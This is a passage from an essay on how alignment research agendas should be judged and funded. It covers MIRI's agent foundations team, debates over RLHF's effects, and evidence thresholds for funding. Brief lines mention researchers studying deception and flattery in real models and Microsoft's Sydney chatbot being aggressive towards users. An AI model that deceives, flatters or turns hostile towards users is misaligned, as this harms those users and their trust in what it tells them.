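The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. In that month's newsletter, MIRI praised the team's "stellar work" and said that Soares and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about significant results "within the relevant timeframes". The leadership had considered giving the team a different focus, or keeping it as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella with its own restricted funding, but decided that parting was best. The researchers planned to continue their work independently.

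Soares and Yudkowsky still thought that humanity lacked the understanding it needed to align AI smarter than humans, but they had stopped expecting this kind of research to supply it in time. Research can be necessary for a goal and still not be worth much if nobody can finish it before the deadline.

The departure also shows that calling an agenda worth pursuing does little to protect it. Dewey, Krakovna and MIRI's staff had all seen some value in the work, and none of them had to withdraw that judgement when the team left. A team also needs a particular organisation to keep funding it. But this case doesn't establish a general rule about how agendas survive, because this agenda depended unusually heavily on a single organisation and its founders' beliefs.

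### The 2017 decision in hindsight

After the team left, the agenda regained a prominent advocate in Richard Ngo. In *What just happened* (2026), he calls agent foundations the only part of alignment research he considers "reliably good to generically promote". Ngo had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and had been fairly dismissive of the agenda during his first five years in AI safety. He took it up about two years before writing the post, and acknowledges that he is now praising his own field.

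Ngo blames Open Philanthropy for making the agenda a small niche. In 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million, university groups almost $10 million and OpenAI $30 million. He says Dewey's main objection to the agenda was its lack of support among AI researchers, but most of them didn't yet take the risk seriously, and MIRI had seen it years before they did. Ngo thinks a funder willing to take risks should have given MIRI more money than it could use.

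Dewey gave great weight to field-building but doubted that the theory would apply to real systems. He also counted MIRI's foresight in its favour, though this foresight is better evidence that MIRI understood the problem than that it could produce the theory. In a comment, Dai added that more money in 2016 would have supported a plan for a small team to build a self-improving AI. Ngo questioned whether MIRI still had this plan by 2016. He also replied that the plan's first step was to solve agent foundations, so it would have failed harmlessly.

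Ngo's complaint about size is stronger. MIRI may have been the right size in 2017, but the rest of the field then grew explosively. On the logarithmic curve, a field that doubles its staff should roughly double each of its agendas, so an agenda kept at a fixed size gradually becomes understaffed. Dewey's judgement therefore needed revising as the field grew, unless the agenda's prospects were getting worse.

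The strongest AI systems turned out to be large neural networks, broadly similar to those of 2017, which weakened the case for funding the theory as insurance against something quite different. Ngo accepts this. In a later part of *What just happened*, where he also criticises the habit of justifying research by its marginal impact, he says he is excited about the theory as a way to align neural networks themselves. He therefore has to answer Dewey's original doubt about whether the theory can apply to such systems.

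Ngo's claim that the work is reliably good is also different from saying that it does the most good. He fears, as Critch did, that most other alignment research speeds up AI. Commenters asked why a deeper theory of intelligence would not do the same. Ngo said he had intuitions about this but called it a gap he still had to bridge. One early contributor, whom a well-known paper in the field credits with its main result, doubted that agent foundations had much connection to the AI systems now in development. The contributor called it "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and left the question of funding to others.

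Events since 2017 can't show who was right about the odds. An agenda with a 10% chance of helping will fail 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance will fail 80% of the time, so one failure favours the lower figure by only 9 to 8. It would take 19 independent failures of similar agendas to favour it by 9 to 1, and agent foundations hasn't clearly failed, since people are still working on it. Shallow Review's *Theory*, part of a survey of alignment research, lists ten papers on agent foundations and four on the related problem of AI systems that modify themselves.

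### AI systems that prove theorems

MIRI's leaders gave up on the agenda mainly because they thought it was too slow, so anything that makes mathematics much faster could change its value. Yudhister Kumar argued in *Theory uplift differentially benefits safety* (2026) that AI systems were improving faster at mathematics than at automating AI research. That should leave a period in which people can use AI to prove guarantees about AI systems before AI research speeds up as much. Kumar expected an AI system to be better than almost any human expert at proving well-specified statements by early 2027. Guarantees are now becoming easier to produce, and they are worth more if alignment is hard, since ordinary methods may be enough if it is easy.

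Kumar's argument concerns the value of additional mathematical work on safety in general, of which agent foundations is only a part. Kumar quoted an AI model's estimate that total investment in the few relevant organisations was about $105–145 million, which is tiny compared with the philanthropic money expected from AI fortunes. But Kumar thought these organisations were shorter of talent and capacity to grow than of money, so funders might not be able to buy much more of this work quickly.

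Several commenters replied that proofs were not the bottleneck. One thought that there were essentially no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with advanced AI, and that the difficult part was turning a confused question about minds or goals into a mathematical one. Kumar agreed that conceptual insight was needed, but argued that making proofs easier to produce would help there too, because researchers could test the consequences of a proposed definition much faster.

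Suppose that dangerous AI is ten years away and that human researchers would need 30 years to complete a useful theory. If proofs take up half of that time and AI makes them instant, the theory still takes 15 years and arrives too late. If proofs take up four fifths, the theory takes six years and arrives in time. Whether the same advance in AI would save the agenda therefore depends on how much of the researchers' time goes to proving things rather than finding concepts.

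It would also change which people the agenda needs. A mathematician whose main skill is proving theorems would add less, while someone who can find the right definitions might add more, as Africa expects for alignment research in general. *What’s the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026) asks whether AI systems could search for insights as well as proofs, and reports a sense that many people still consider agent foundations research too slow. If AI systems can supply the concepts too, both the objection about time and the case for training more people to do the work become much weaker.

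## Is it too easy to show that an agenda is worth pursuing?

Critics and supporters of agent foundations could agree that it had some value, but that did little to settle how much work on it there should be. A funder learns little from the claim that an agenda has some value if people can say the same of almost any agenda. Some critics even think such modest claims do damage.

### When a few projects do most of the good

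In *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2013) compared 108 health interventions by the years of healthy life they save for each $1,000. The figures ranged from 0.02 to 300, with a median of 5, so the best intervention did 60 times as much good per dollar as the median and 15,000 times as much as the worst. Even among interventions against HIV and AIDS, the best did 1,400 times as much good per dollar as the worst, which was treatment for Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer that often affects people with AIDS. Yet rich countries would consider even that treatment worth paying for. A project that meets a rich country's standard could therefore still fall almost anywhere in the range. Ord wants most of the money to go to the very best interventions.

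This is a good objection to a low bar, but not to using a bar at all. A funder who can still buy more of the best intervention has a bar of 300, and nothing much worse will clear it. The bar should fall to 5 only when everything better has all the money it can use. Real budgets don't always fund the best options first, so an agenda may beat whatever the money would otherwise have bought and still do a sixtieth of the good the money could have done. Advocates should therefore say how far above the bar they think their agenda is.

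A wide spread also weakens part of the case for preferring the modest claim. In the earlier measurement example, the rivals were nearly as good as the leader. Suppose instead that one in ten projects worth at least 1 unit is worth at least 10, one in ten of those is worth at least 100, and so on. Then the best project is more than twice as good as the runner-up half the time, however many projects there are. When the gap is that large, finding the best project takes less evidence and matters more.

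People disagree about how wide the spread is. A critic on the page for *Giving what we can*, a Development Drums podcast with Ord, objected to ranking drugs, condoms and education by price as if they were otherwise comparable. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, has argued that charities seldom differ by factors of thousands after accounting for their indirect effects and the chance of being wrong about them. He suggested that they differ by at most 10 to 100 times, and by less than about five times within one field.

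Suppose one project does 1 unit of direct good and another does 100, and each does 50 more by training people and spreading ideas. The totals are 51 and 150, so the ratio between them falls from 100 to about 3. Or suppose there are no indirect effects, but there is a 10% chance that the evaluator has swapped the two values. The expected values are then about 11 and 90, a ratio of about 8. But indirect effects narrow the gap only if they are similar for both projects. If better research also trains better researchers, the indirect effects may leave the gap as wide as before.

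In 2023 Benjamin Todd collected the available studies for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and estimated that the best measurable interventions in an area are usually about 3 to 10 times as cost-effective as the average one. These ratios are much smaller than Ord's, partly because a few excellent interventions pull the average far above the median. Noise in the estimates matters too. Suppose that projects typically differ from the median by a factor of ten, that estimates are typically wrong by a factor of ten, and that both follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A project that seems 100 times as good as the median then has an expected value only 2.7 times that of a project picked at random.

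Nobody has comparable figures for alignment research. The researchers in Sempere's first experiment judged some works to be enormously more valuable than others, but the works were very dissimilar. Knowing that an agenda is worth pursuing gives a funder most of what matters if serious agendas differ in value by a factor of three, but very little if they differ by a factor of a thousand.

### A reason for everything

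Richard Ngo thinks modest claims have done harm. In the August 2026 part of *What just happened*, he argues that people can justify almost any research by its marginal effects, because the future could go in so many ways. Suppose there are ten plausible futures, and a project is as likely to help as to harm in each. The chance that it helps in none of them is about 1 in 1,000, so its advocates can nearly always describe a future in which it helps. Such a description is therefore little evidence that the project is good on balance. Ngo thinks people with money, prestige or a sense of purpose at stake focus on the futures that suit them, and that the alignment community was too polite to point this out.

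Ngo's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge an AI model's answers and the model learns to give answers they rate highly. Alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic applied it to language models, partly as a first step towards supervising systems whose work people can't easily check. Ngo says that this first step helped turn language models into products, but that the next step more or less never came. OpenAI's raters preferred a model trained with RLHF to one over 100 times larger, although the comparison may have favoured the smaller model because it was trained on the judgements of similar raters. ChatGPT, which also used RLHF, then drew many billions of dollars into AI.

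People often defended this work by saying that someone else would do it anyway. Ngo points out that this other person was usually another alignment researcher making the same argument. Suppose any one of three companies could bring useful chatbots forward by two years, and the other two would add nothing. Each company can truthfully say that withdrawing would change nothing, yet together they have caused the two-year acceleration. Considering only each company's marginal effect leaves out this joint harm, just as it left out the joint benefit of a five-person research team.

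Another defence was that faster progress now would prevent a more sudden jump later, because people would already have made the easy improvements. Ngo replies that everyone who sped up one ingredient of AI assumed that some other ingredient would hold progress back, until safety-minded people were speeding up nearly all of them. A commenter thought Ngo had misread the argument, which is about how fast AI improves once it is close to being dangerous. If AI reaches that level earlier, there are fewer chips to improve it further, so people may have more time to study it.

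Christiano (2023), who helped develop RLHF, had already defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. He argued that researchers can't make much progress on harder alignment problems until they have built the basic solution and seen where it fails. More ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate in front of a human judge, need the same machinery. He also thought that other people would have developed RLHF before long, and that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. He later added a guess that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up the arrival of powerful AI by a few days.

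A critic in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought the effect was larger, and compared ChatGPT's influence to an extra $10 billion of investment in AI, on top of a yearly total of $200–500 billion. Christiano replied that a 2–5% increase might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks, and that releasing ChatGPT had probably brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought this money counted for three to five times as much as ordinary AI investment, because more of it went towards human-level AI. That would turn one or two weeks into three to ten.

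They also disagreed about how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF. Christiano gave more credit to the convenient chat window and to a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Soon afterwards Microsoft released a chatbot, known as Sydney, that was aggressive towards its users. The critic took this as a sign that imitation was no substitute for RLHF, but relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Christiano found it more compelling to object that most of the research meant to build on RLHF had not worked well with the models of the time. If that research had to wait for stronger models, there was less to gain from starting early.

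Ngo suspects motivated reasoning and complains that Christiano's defence originally didn't mention ChatGPT. But some evidence counts against this suspicion. Yudkowsky, who was as worried about AI as anyone and had no stake in OpenAI, praised a follow-up paper for measuring how far it could push the method before the method broke down. Ngo said this moved him a little towards seeing the work as a reasonable bet that had turned out badly. Christiano also left OpenAI for a small theory group, an odd choice for someone seeking prestige.

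The strongest reply to Ngo came from Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on supervising AI. Marks would probably have made the same choices as Christiano, but was willing to change course if those choices had made things worse. Marks thought Ngo had listed the downsides and assumed that the benefits were close to zero. Marks argued that today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, that they reason in text people can read, and that they are useful for some tasks that can't be scored automatically. Ngo answered that this was mostly luck, and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise.

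If so, Ngo can't show that the research did more harm than good either, and he says that claim isn't his main point. He is more confident that a community that accepts justifications nobody can check won't be able to tell sincere ones from convenient ones. In September 2026, responding to Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he wrote that ties to the company had led safety researchers, including himself, to act with low integrity.

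Ngo wants people to treat any appeal to such uncheckable alternatives as rationalisation unless the person making it has shown unusual integrity, for example by criticising an employer. He also wants researchers to state publicly which beliefs their plans depend on, and to choose as if many others would make the same choice. One commenter feared that norms this strict would rule out too much good work. The last norm also doesn't always favour caution. Another commenter concluded that if everyone who worries about AI left the companies building it, the people who stayed would build it less carefully.

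Most of the justifications Ngo attacks do not show that research is worth pursuing in the full sense, because they leave out the futures in which it does harm. A project with a 20% chance of doing 10 units of good and an 80% chance of doing 3 units of harm has an expected value of −0.4, however convincing the good future sounds. Demanding a top-priority claim instead wouldn't solve the problem, because people rationalise those too. For example, Ngo distrusts the argument that a company should race ahead because it is more responsible than its rivals.

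### Recruiting with one claim and defending another

Suppose an agenda's advocates tell students that it is humanity's best hope, but tell a sceptical reviewer that surely a few people should look into it. The bold claim attracts people and money but is harder to defend than the modest one. In 2005 the philosopher Nicholas Shackel named this kind of switch a "motte and bailey", after a medieval castle. People want to live in the bailey, the pleasant enclosed land, but it is hard to defend. When attackers come, they retreat to the motte, a cramped tower on a mound, and return once the attackers leave.

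People can make both claims honestly. An advocate may be 90% sure that an agenda is worth pursuing and 30% sure that it is the best, and tell everyone both figures. Or two advocates may disagree, and a critic who treats them as one person will think they have switched claims when neither has. Someone may also retreat to the modest claim because the criticism was right, but then they should change what they tell students too.

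One way to test for a switch is to compare the share of resources the modest claim would justify with the share the advocates want. Suppose a field has 200 researchers, and an agenda's defenders say under questioning that it is a twentieth as important as everything else in the field combined. On the logarithmic curve, staff should be roughly proportional to importance, so this agenda should get nine or ten people. If its defenders are trying to recruit 60, they are relying on a claim that it is nearly nine times as important as they admitted. They may reply that the curve is wrong, but then they are at least arguing about what share of resources the agenda should get.

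Krakovna's portfolio argument justifies having a team work on agent foundations, while the claim that this work is the overwhelming priority would justify giving it most of the field's resources. An advocate who wants a fifth of those resources needs an argument between these two in strength.

Critics can switch claims too. One reader of *What just happened* liked it but noticed "a kind of Motte-and-Bailey effect". Ngo's narrower claim is that alignment researchers deceived themselves about what they were doing. His advice to become independent of the existing field also depends on the broader claim that most current safety work won't hold up in the long run. As the reader suggested, the narrower claim would support telling people they may keep seeking power if they admit it and stop calling it safety.

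### How large a bet

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference, Garfinkel (2018) distinguished the two claims for AI risk as a whole. Probably fewer than 100 people then worked on AI safety or governance with the very long term in mind, and about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants went to risks from AI. Garfinkel thought the area was much more promising than most, because there were plausible ways to help and hardly anyone was trying. But he said that how much money and effort it should get depended on arguments that mostly weren't "very fleshed out yet".

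Garfinkel thought people moved too quickly from "AI will transform the world" to "we should work on AI". The steam engine transformed the world too, but it is hard to see what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialisation go better in ways that would still matter today. He also found gaps in three more specific arguments: that AI might cause wars between great powers, make bad decisions permanent, or lead to catastrophic accidents. The published case for accidents consisted mostly of one book and some essays. It relied on thought experiments, such as a machine that turns all the world's resources into paperclips, and most of it predated the rise of deep learning.

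The evidence has changed a lot since then. Researchers can now study deception and flattery in real models, as Chen and colleagues did, instead of imagining them. Some of Garfinkel's doubts have also held up. He questioned whether one system would suddenly leap far ahead of all the others, and Ngo now says that progress has been much more gradual than Yudkowsky first predicted. Investment in the field has also grown enormously. None of this settles how to divide the money. Like the whole field in 2018, many individual agendas have a plausible case for some work but no worked-out case for any particular amount.

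Garfinkel also warned of "justification drift", in which people stay committed to a cause while their reasons for it change. He had noticed it in himself. Concern about accidents had first drawn him to AI, but by 2018 he gave relatively more weight to the danger of conflict. Such a change may be sensible, so he treated it as a warning sign, not proof of bad reasoning.

The case for agent foundations has drifted in this way. The aim was first to design an aligned AI from scratch, and later to align neural networks. Drift is more worrying when the same people keep finding new reasons for what they were already doing, but here the supporters have changed too. Soares and Yudkowsky lost hope in the agenda, and Ngo took it up.

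### Agendas too new to have evidence

If funders demanded proof that an agenda is the top priority before paying for any of it, new agendas would never start, because they need money to produce the evidence. Few established agendas could provide that proof either. When asked whether other causes had more decisive arguments than AI, Garfinkel said that none had an especially decisive one.

Suppose an established agenda does 20 units of good for every $10 million. A new one has a 10% chance of doing 100 units with the same money, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 10 units, so it ranks below the established agenda. But suppose a $1 million pilot would show whether it works. A funder with $11 million who gives it all to the established agenda gets 22 units. If the funder pays for the pilot and then puts the other $10 million into whichever agenda looks better, the expected total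 is 28 units. The pilot would be worth paying for even if the new agenda had only a 3% chance of working.

The pilot has value only because its result can change what the funder does next. RLHF went through a similar test. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought training AI on expensive human judgements was impractical. His team's first project worked surprisingly well and helped change that view. A prototype with language models in mid-2017 didn't look promising enough to expand, and the larger effort came the following year. Theoretical work is harder to test this way, because two years without a theorem may mean the problem is hopeless or just hard.

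A funder can avoid both mistakes by asking for more evidence as the request grows. Three researchers who want two years' pay should show that their idea has a realistic chance of working, that this chance is worth more than whatever the money would otherwise buy, and that some result would persuade them to stop. Advocates who want a tenth of the field should also show how far their agenda exceeds that standard and why the last people to join would still add enough. Those who want most of the field have to compare their agenda with its rivals, since it would take researchers from them. If they all write down their reasons at the start, others can check later whether the reasons or the claim have changed.

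Small requests still need close scrutiny when the research could do harm, because even a cheap pilot can spread a dangerous idea. In early 2023 a group of alignment researchers in Prague noticed several easy ways to make language models more capable and decided not to write about them. One member commented on Ngo's post that the group had received almost no credit for this and had struggled to raise money and keep staff. Funders who want researchers to take such harms seriously may have to reward them for work they chose not to do, though another commenter pointed out that anyone can claim not to have done something.
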